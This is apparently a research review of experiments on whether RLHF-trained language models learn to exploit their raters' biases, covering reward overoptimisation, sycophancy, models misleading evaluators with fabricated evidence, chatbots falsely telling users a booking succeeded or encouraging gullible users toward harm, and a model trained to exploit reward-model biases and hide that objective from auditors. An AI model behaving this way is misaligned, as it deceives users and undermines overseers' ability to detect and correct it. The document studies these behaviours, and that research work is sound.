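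Pretrained models predict average judgements better than individual ones. This is only a small obstacle to exploiting raters' biases when a model is trained on ratings from a large pool, because the biases that matter there are the ones raters share. Predicting individuals would matter more for a chatbot that learns from one user's reactions over many conversations. A policy would also benefit from guessing which of its raters are experts, but it would need a clue in the prompt.

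### Predicting a rating is different from predicting an error

If a language model usually agrees with human raters about which of two answers is better, that is weak evidence that it can predict their errors. Suppose that raters choose the worse answer in 200 of 1,000 pairs. A model that always identifies the better answer agrees with them 80% of the time and predicts none of their errors.

A second model might predict 120 of the 200 errors, while wrongly predicting an error in 80 of the other 800 pairs. It would agree with the raters 84% of the time. That is only 4 percentage points more than the first model, which predicts none of the raters' errors. A study that reports only overall agreement could easily miss how much better the second model predicts those errors.

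Li and colleagues made the bolder claim in *Generalist Reward Models* (2025) that any model trained to predict text already contains a reward model, which developers can read out without collecting ratings. The idea comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. Here the agent is whoever wrote the training text, and each token is an action.

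A language model computes a raw score $f(s,a)$ for each possible next token $a$ after the text $s$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{f(s,b)}}$$

The same formula describes an agent that usually, but not always, picks the action with the highest expected future reward. So we can treat $f(s,a)$ as the total reward expected from token $a$ onwards. Let $V(s) = \ln \sum_b e^{f(s,b)}$ be the value of having reached the text $s$, with a value of zero once the answer is finished. The reward for the token itself is its score minus the value of the text $s'$ that it leads to:

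$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - V(s')$$

Since $f(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$, the values cancel when we add up the rewards for a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, except for the first one:

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = \ln \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

$V(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the total ranks complete answers in order of their probability under the model.

This makes the claim less alarming and less useful than it first appears. The reward read out of a base model in this way measures how likely people are to write an answer, but raters judge how much they like it. Both may be high for a myth that is common online, but they can also conflict. For instance, every extra token lowers an answer's probability, while raters slightly prefer longer answers. Instruction-tuned models (those finetuned to follow requests) can also supply such a reward, but it may reflect the feedback used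 to tune them.

A base model might still predict ratings if the rating is part of the text. A researcher could write out a question, an answer and the words "The rater's score was", then check the probability the model gives each possible score. These probabilities draw on the model's training text about people reacting to answers. They are different from the probability of the answer itself, and the derivation above gives no reason to expect them to be accurate.

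### Tastes inherited from pretraining

Reward models usually start out as language models, so they can inherit preferences from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

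They then used psychologists' lists of *agency* words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and *communion* words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Across 54 versions of the questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

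The ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they favor agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models.

These reward models could have differed because their developers used different data. Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models gave to 82 nouns. They found it in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so the leaning existed before any training on ratings.

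To compare whole vocabularies, they used the exact solution for RLHF in reverse. If one model were the result of training another for reward, the reward would have to be

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ doesn't depend on the answer. They weighted this difference by how likely the two models were to use each token, so that nonsense tokens wouldn't dominate. For the small instruction-tuned pair, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and almost lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

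In the most important experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model on the same rated comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand training steps, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data reduced the gap, but reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

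Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, had a still stronger leaning towards communion, and even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap with Llama or Gemma. A pair of reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that group had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

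The reward models in the controlled experiment started from instruction-tuned models, so some of what they inherited could have come from that tuning rather than from pretraining. Nearly all the tests also used one-word answers. Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so a reward model has to fall back on pretraining for such questions. Raters' preference for longer answers, by contrast, can affect almost any comparison, so a reward model should need much less data to learn it.

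When two reward models trained on the same choices disagree, at least one is wrong about the people who made those choices. Some of the gap between predicted and actual ratings, $\hat r - h$, therefore comes from pretraining. This complicates the argument that a pretrained model will find its raters' weaknesses easily. The model may predict their judgements wrongly at first, and a policy trained on its scores would then learn to satisfy preferences that the raters don't have.

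The leaning can also count twice. Suppose the reward model's score is the raters' true average plus a small bonus for whatever the starting model found likely, $\hat r = h + \gamma \ln \pi_0$. Putting this into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\beta\gamma}\, e^{\beta h(y)}$$

If $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5, an answer that was twice as likely as another under the starting model becomes about 2.8 times as likely, even before counting the raters' real preferences. A stronger KL penalty reduces this increase but keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which already favors the same answer. Christian and colleagues similarly argue that adjusting the penalty addresses only half the problem.

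### When the rater is also a language model

AI raters have systematic biases too, although they don't get tired. Known examples include preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position and for their own writing. If the policy and the rater come from the same model, the rater's preference for its own writing could raise the policy's scores even if the policy doesn't predict the rater's judgements.

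Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, had a language model search for further biases. It starts with a list of seven known ones and works as follows:

1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of the known biases, while trying to leave the answer's conclusion unchanged.
2. The AI rater under test compares the pair and explains its choice. When it picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its reasoning in more depth.
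3. The teacher reads these explanations and describes any new bias they suggest.
4. The teacher rewrites wrong answers in a separate test set to appeal to the new bias. If the AI rater then makes more errors than before, the bias joins the list.

The procedure found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven AI raters. One was a preference for new or unusual information, whether or not it was better. On questions with objectively correct answers, rewriting the wrong answers to suit these biases raised the raters' error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, which is worse than guessing. Lai and colleagues also built a harder test from such rewrites, and four of five more powerful models did no better than chance on it.

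A bias counted as real if it raised the error rate at all, so some of the listed biases may be due to chance. Among three Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, the number of biases found fell from 48 to 27 to 19, which suggests that better raters have fewer weaknesses, or at least less obvious ones.

One language model, the teacher, described the regular errors of another, the rater, and then wrote answers that exploited them. This is close to what the pessimists expect a policy to do. But the teacher was an instruction-tuned model with access to the rater's mistakes and explanations, whereas a policy in training receives only scores unless developers also give it the rater's written reasons.

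*BiasScope* doesn't show that a closely related model predicts an AI rater best, as we would expect if shared training text made the rater easier to predict. The teacher was a Qwen model, yet errors rose by about 6.3 points on average for the four Qwen raters and 7.8 points for the other three. This comparison is rough, because some raters may be easier to fool than others. A fair comparison would use teachers from several model families on the same raters.

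### How to test whether a base model predicts raters' errors

None of these studies tests whether a base model can predict raters' errors and identify them as errors. Hewitt and colleagues tested a model already trained with RLHF, Binz and colleagues predicted choices in psychology tasks, and Christian and colleagues measured tastes without comparing them with what the raters wanted. A direct test would take fairly few resources.

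A test of whether a pretrained model can predict its raters' biases needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be correct. It also needs several human raters for each pair, to distinguish an error they share from one rater's slip. The misconception pairs that Sharma and colleagues used are a good template, but the test needs new pairs because a recent base model may have been trained on the old ones.

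A base model doesn't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers would put each pair inside a document for the model to continue. One version could describe a participant who has two minutes and can't look anything up, and end just before the participant chooses. Another could end just before a specialist who has checked every claim gives a verdict. The model's probabilities for "A" and "B" would then give two predictions for the same pair, one of the rater's choice and one of the correct choice.

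The most informative pairs are those that most raters got wrong. If the model predicts that the specialist will choose the correct answer and the participant will choose the false one, it has predicted the participant's error and recognized it as an error. If it predicts that both will choose the false answer, it may just be making the same mistake as the raters. A policy built from that model could still earn a high rating by repeating the falsehood, but this would not require any knowledge of the raters.

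The test should compare the base model's predictions with those of a simple rule, such as "raters choose the longer or more confident answer." If the model does no better than the rule, the test gives no evidence that it has learned anything about what raters believe. Changing the description of the participant would be a further check. At least for questions about supplements, the errors predicted for a hurried amateur should mostly disappear when the document describes a pharmacologist with a library. Repeating the test on the model after RLHF would show how much of its ability to predict judgements came from the ratings.

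## Training experiments with fallible raters

Even a policy that could predict all its raters' errors might never learn from training to exploit them. To find out, researchers train a policy on imperfect ratings, or use such ratings to select among its answers, and then judge the results by a better standard, because raters can't detect their own errors. For example, raters who never open references would think a chatbot's answers about supplements had improved if training had taught it to invent references.

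New ratings from the same people can expose the reward model's errors but not the bias those people share. Measuring that bias requires a standard closer to true quality, such as an answer key or a full set of tests for a computer program. The best-known early experiments mostly lacked such a standard, so they are better evidence about reward models than about raters.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

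Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They knew that in an earlier study of the same method, raters had preferred text copied from the source, and the trained model had mostly copied. The raters liked the summaries, but that study's researchers thought them fairly poor, and discovered the mismatch only because they judged summaries themselves.

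Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The raters matched a researcher's choice 77% of the time, about as often as two researchers matched each other (73%). Raters preferred summaries from the smaller of the resulting policies to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

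The researchers also varied the KL penalty. As they weakened it, raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Since the raters noticed the decline, the errors that caused it were in the reward model. The experiment would not have revealed an error that the raters and researchers shared.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this rise and fall without paying for human ratings. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the raters and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and treated the large model's score as the truth. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

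$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on things like the proxy's size. Under the best-of-N formula, the true score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better true scores.

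Light-tailed noise that is independent of quality can't explain this fall, as Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy earned a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting model, but its true score was no higher. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Stopping early limits the damage, but a developer still has to know when to stop and can't tell that from the proxy score.

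Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from training because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same size. The commenter had passed on to Davis a report that larger models exploit rater mistakes more. Gao and colleagues found no such effect, though they tried only two sizes. A policy's knowledge of people also had little chance to matter in their experiment, because the mistakes it could exploit were the quirks of a small neural network, which no one writes about online.

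Selection is enough to explain both sets of results. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy at all, and it overoptimised too.

### Sycophancy under a real reward model

Sharma and colleagues studied a case closer to human bias. They optimised for the reward model used to train Claude 2, which sometimes scored false answers that agreed with the user above corrections. They measured several kinds of sycophancy directly, for example by checking whether a model's answer changed with the user's stated opinion. With best-of-N sampling and during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds increased and others did not.

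The comparison reward model was the original one with a request for truthful answers added to the prompts it scored. Selecting answers with the original reward model produced more sycophancy than selecting with the comparison one. So even where the original reward model didn't increase sycophancy, it left some that a better one would have removed.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it is still somewhat unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining. Training can reinforce a habit of agreeing that the policy already has, so the results don't require it to model a rater.

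### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Sharma and colleagues showed that people sometimes prefer a persuasive falsehood, but they generated the falsehoods by instructing a model to persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training would produce persuasive falsehoods without that instruction. They called this outcome "unintended sophistry" and looked for it in two tasks with known answers.

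In the first task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. People with no time limit had already determined which answer was correct. In the second task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem. Problems have 34 tests on average.

The policies started from 7-billion-parameter models finetuned on example answers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a general reward model, built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another on a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This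 reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

The final judges were people. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run tests of their own. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model they were judging. Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but it changed the verdicts considerably:

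| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

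The pattern in the reading results resembles the supplement example. The starting model already made up evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or contradicted the answer it was meant to support. After training, the made-up evidence was more convincing. One wrong answer about academic publishing included made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model also argued more consistently for its wrong answers, while the starting model sometimes ended up defending the other option.

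In programming, the trained policy wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on running tests. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the tests people write, but it could have learned to pass those tests without predicting them. People test programs on simple inputs, and training rewarded programs that handled simple inputs. Selection by reward also explains the reading results, because the starting model produced some convincing fabrications and the reward favoured them. The experiment didn't vary what the policy knew about its raters, so it can't show that the policy modelled them.

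Control policies trained on true correctness got more answers right, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the rise was smaller partly because the reward didn't depend on the arguments, which stayed unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure.

They also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained programming model. This is consistent with a model that doesn't internally represent what it is doing as deception, though it could equally mean that the probe measured the wrong thing.

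#### A dispute about the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, classified about 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two options and the argument it was scoring, without any of the story, so it could hardly reward the right answer except by luck.

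The policy they trained with this code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They then reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance.

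In this last run, reward rose and accuracy hardly moved. Chandna and colleagues say that the exploitation had already disappeared, because they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. But the result is close to the pattern Wen and colleagues originally reported, so it supports the critics less than they suggest. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study, and no one has checked whether the policy, which is right 72% of the time, is more persuasive than before in the other 28%.

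*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They point out that common training software shortens texts, and say they withheld the story to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. That is a reasonable description of hurried raters, but the original paper didn't mention either choice and presented the result as something that emerges from standard practice.

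The results of the original experiment and the full-story rerun are consistent if the effect of training depends on whether the policy can find a better answer and whether that answer earns more reward. When the policy couldn't find the correct answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training improved the policy's arguments. When both could read the story, giving the correct answer was the easier way to get a high score. A chatbot whose raters don't read the references is somewhere between these two cases.

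The programming result is less doubtful. The training code cut short roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun this experiment and say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### Users who reveal what they will reward

A chatbot usually has no information about its paid raters, but it may have a record of its earlier conversations with a user. Companies also have an incentive to train on users' reactions, as OpenAI did for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. Williams and colleagues tested what this kind of training could do, using language models to play the users.

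The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each training round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers kept the conversations with the best and worst feedback. They then used a training method designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to make the model respond more as it had in the best-rated conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated ones. They also used GPT-4o-mini to judge how harmful the answers were.

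When every user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, users who wanted to take drugs or steal rewarded a chatbot for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, much as Lang and colleagues' theorem about hidden outcomes would suggest. The starting model behaved well almost everywhere, but random variation in its answers was enough for training to find small steps towards higher reward, and each cycle started from the previous cycle's policy.

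Not every user would reward a model for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only a fraction of users exploitable. They put a short history of each user in the prompt, including character traits such as "gullible" or "independent". A policy that encouraged everyone would have lost reward with most users. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest ordinary advice.

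In two nearly identical prompts written to illustrate this, a chef called Mateo describes losing his temper with his staff and his wife. One prompt presents him as independent and the other as gullible. The policy praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to help him explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

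This looks like rater modelling, but training included both kinds of user, so selection could have produced it by linking encouragement to cues such as "gullible". In follow-up experiments, where half of the users were exploitable, the policy could also learn to target people by arbitrary traits, though it had a little more trouble in some versions. This suggests that it didn't need to understand gullibility.

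The researchers also gave policies a private space to reason before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like strategic manipulation, but more often it justified whatever training had rewarded, for example by explaining why encouragement was good for the user. A policy that reasons this way may exploit people without writing a plan to do so.

Checks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Even policies trained with fully exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model on public tests. The differences vanished when 2% of users were exploitable. General tests rarely contain the cue that triggers the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data.

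The users were language models instructed what to like, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice. Williams and colleagues also point out that the effect doesn't fully carry over to ordinary RLHF, because the policy normally can't tell one paid rater from another.

### A habit that comes with better answers

Training can also spread a habit that raters don't like. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained on those rankings.

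Given two otherwise similar answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in the training comparisons, when only one answer contained "AI", that answer almost always won. Only the winner contained it in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the loser did in 0.12%. When people labelled such pairs, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

On ordinary prompts, the model used the keyword in 19% of its answers before training and in 100% after reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also raised the rate to 100%. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. Answers improved in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at quality would have judged the methods successful.

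The reward model had learned the association and scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs, although the rater it imitated preferred the version without. This error was part of the problem. But when Hahm and colleagues repeated best-of-N with four public reward models that scored answers without the keyword higher, its frequency still rose, because the good answers were the ones that contained it. Correcting how the reward model scored the keyword would not have prevented that rise. As the covariance theorem implies, whether a habit becomes more common depends on whether it correlates with reward among the answers the model actually gives.

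A control experiment confirms this. When the researchers made answers with and without the keyword about equally good, best-of-N no longer made the keyword more frequent. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33%.

The words "can you" weren't essential either. In a version that mixed the two kinds of answer on every prompt, the share of selected answers with the keyword rose from 45.4% at N = 1 to 65.0% at N = 2 and 97.2% at N = 16. If a keyword answer always beat one without, the share at N = 2 would be about 70%, so 65.0% is close to the maximum. Brand promotion, sexism and expressions of self-preservation also became more common under best-of-N when the researchers tied them to better answers.

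The policy earned its high ratings with better answers, so this isn't quite exploiting a rater. "Tampering" also suggests more intent than the experiment involves. Hahm and colleagues say that the model needs no awareness of its training, and selection explains all of the results. They created the link between quality and habit themselves and leave open whether such links arise naturally. It seems plausible that some do. In internet text, for example, people who write careful answers may also share other habits or opinions, and a base model could reproduce the combination.

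Attempts to fix the problem also limited the gains in answer quality. With two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, at most 59% and 67% of answers contained the keyword, but the policies trained with them beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the keyword reached 100% of answers, and the policy won more than 90% of comparisons. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons of the trained policy's answers had reduced the effect by the fifth round, when both answers in most of the new pairs contained "AI", but the answers then improved more slowly.

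### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers who know about a bias usually try to remove it from the reward. Length is the most common target. Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons by length, which shortened one policy's answers without making them worse, but other corrections have been less successful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the rise and fall Gao and colleagues described also occurs with methods such as DPO. A length correction changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but answers still got worse under heavy optimisation, and the correction may have made the decline steeper.

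Williams and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a user asked about a film festival after the tool had failed, the policy didn't mention the error and suggested that subtitles can be tiring. This behaviour is harder to recognise as deception, and the filter did not remove it.

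Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this is a general risk. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a public reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the Llama model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its results on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these effects.

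The exact solution from earlier shows how a correction can have such side effects. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's length and its confidence, with weights $w_\ell$ and $w_c$. Suppose also that both features are normally distributed among the starting model's answers, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Training then moves average confidence by

$$\beta\,(w_c + \rho\, w_\ell)$$

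If longer answers contain more hedging, $\rho$ is negative. With $\beta = 1$, $\rho = -0.5$, $w_\ell = 0.6$ and $w_c = 0.4$, confidence rises by 0.1. Setting $w_\ell$ to zero removes the reward for length, and confidence then rises by 0.4. The increase is larger because the reward for length had encouraged hedging, which offset part of the reward for confidence.

Examining the corrected reward would not reveal this, because its weight on length is zero, as intended, and its weight on confidence is unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved the pressure to another bias or went too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The damage appears in the policy's answers after training, which come from a different distribution.

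Their experiment leaves some doubt about the mechanism. A model under pressure to be brief may drop its caveats and reasoning steps, which would make it sound more confident and get more answers wrong, whether or not the reward model scores confidence higher. The outcome is equally bad for a developer either way. Selection during training is enough to explain the result in both cases, and the policy doesn't need to notice that one way of earning reward no longer works and look for another.

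None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem. They recommend testing a correction by optimising against the new reward, starting from at least two different models, and then measuring correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. This test would have caught the overconfidence in their own experiment, but it would not catch a shift to a feature no one had thought to measure, such as invented references.

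## Experiments that control what the model knows about its raters

When a policy exploits imperfect ratings, researchers usually can't tell how much it knew about its raters beforehand, so selection remains a possible explanation. A few experiments control this knowledge. The researchers invent weaknesses for a rater, teach them to a model as ordinary text, and then train the model to exploit some of them. The resulting policy should exploit the remaining weaknesses too if it models its rater, but not if it has only picked up habits.

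### Fifty-two invented biases

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) report the fullest experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. These include giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, however unsuitable, and to Python code that names its variables in a style Python programmers avoid. Another is giving lower scores to health answers that suggest seeing a doctor.

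A language model then wrote about 520,000 documents set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these errors. The documents include paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and a food blogger's post about the chocolate. The fictional background makes clear that users don't want the responses these errors favor.

The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished Anthropic chatbot, to predict the documents. They then finetuned it on example answers that exploited 47 of the biases. To produce these examples, they had told the model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan in a private scratchpad, and they deleted the instruction and the planning before training. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward each answer according to how many of the 47 biases it exploited.

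The other five biases appeared only in the documents. One was that reward models like Spanish answers to mention a colour, so the researchers removed every Spanish answer from the finetuning examples. They then measured how often the model exploited each bias in ordinary chats where it could have done so:

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 23% | 17% |
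| After reading the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After finetuning on examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

(The rates don't start at zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway.)

The model learned the documents well. On multiple-choice questions about them, the average probability it gave the correct option rose from 42% to 90%. But its behaviour hardly changed. The three-point rise on the held-out biases is within the margin of error, and the rate for the other 47 fell slightly. This is what we would expect from Davis's distinction between describing a bribe and trying to maximise reward.

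Some of this restraint came from how the documents were marked in training. The researchers had put a marker in front of each one to label it as a document, so that the model wouldn't start producing such texts unprompted. When they left the marker out, reading the documents did make the model exploit the biases more often. So a model can keep what it has read separate from how it answers users, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

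Training on the 47 biases then raised the rate from 20% to 45% for the five that the model had only read about. The researchers got similar results with two other choices of held-out biases. When they repeated the training without the documents, the final rate for the original five was only 20%, so most of the spread to the held-out biases depended on what the model had read.

### Selection as an alternative explanation

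Selection could still explain part of the spread. Marks and colleagues found a few finetuning examples that accidentally exploited a held-out bias, and training may have reinforced that behavior. When they skipped the finetuning examples and went straight from the documents to reinforcement learning, exploitation of the held-out biases still rose.

Reinforcement learning could also have reinforced the held-out biases indirectly, because the researchers didn't remove answers that exploited them. If those answers also tended to exploit a trained bias, they would have earned reward, and the covariance theorem implies that both habits would become more common. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that most of the documents discussed a single bias, so the model is unlikely to have linked two biases just because it read about them together. They think it more likely that the model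 connected all the biases to a common idea of pleasing reward models.

If this is right, this version of selection depends on the model representing what its raters like. The chocolate and the colour words would appear together in its answers only because it represents both as things a reward model likes, so reinforcing one would also reinforce the other.

The version without finetuning examples also shows how knowledge of the biases can help training find an exploit. The researchers used documents without the marker for this version, because a model trained with the marker hardly ever applied the biases and so gave reinforcement learning little to reward. When they also removed the documents, the model learned poorly even on the biases they rewarded directly. The model trained on the documents learned to exploit the biases more readily under the same reward, which is some of the best evidence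 for the commenter's claim to Davis that pretraining makes raters easier to exploit.

### Biases described only in the prompt

A second test used biases that did not appear in the training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had a newly discovered preference, such as for blocks of computer code or the word "riveting". They then asked about a different article. In one example, the question was about a solar panel, and the model put its answer in a needless code block.

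To test whether the model would copy any preference it had just read about, Marks and colleagues wrote versions of the article that attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. They measured how often the model followed the preference when it was attributed to reward models, and subtracted the average rate for the other groups. The difference was close to zero before and after training on the documents, then rose during finetuning and reinforcement learning.

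This test comes closer to isolating rater modelling than any of the training experiments with fallible raters, because it involves a preference that training never rewarded. However, the difference also rose in models that had never read the documents, though by less on average. The researchers don't know why. They suggest it might be related to the general decline in answer quality under heavy training, but note that this wouldn't explain why reward models had more influence than mathematicians.

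The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into a million features. Two of the features that responded to text about reward-model biases were active in over 90% of ordinary chats at the start of the assistant's turn. Strengthening or weakening such features changed how likely the model was to exploit a bias, but often in the opposite direction to what they expected. The features seem to be involved in the behaviour, but it isn't clear how.

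The model's statements about itself are harder to use as evidence. When asked after finetuning why it named Python variables so oddly, it mentioned reward-model biases 23% of the time. It may have been reporting the real cause or repeating the documents, which contain that explanation. The researchers then trained it to hide its objective. The share of its answers that discussed the biases fell from 39% to 3% on prompts designed to expose that objective, while its exploitation of them kept rising.

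### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the resulting model. They used the same documents without the marker, and replaced the finetuning examples and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

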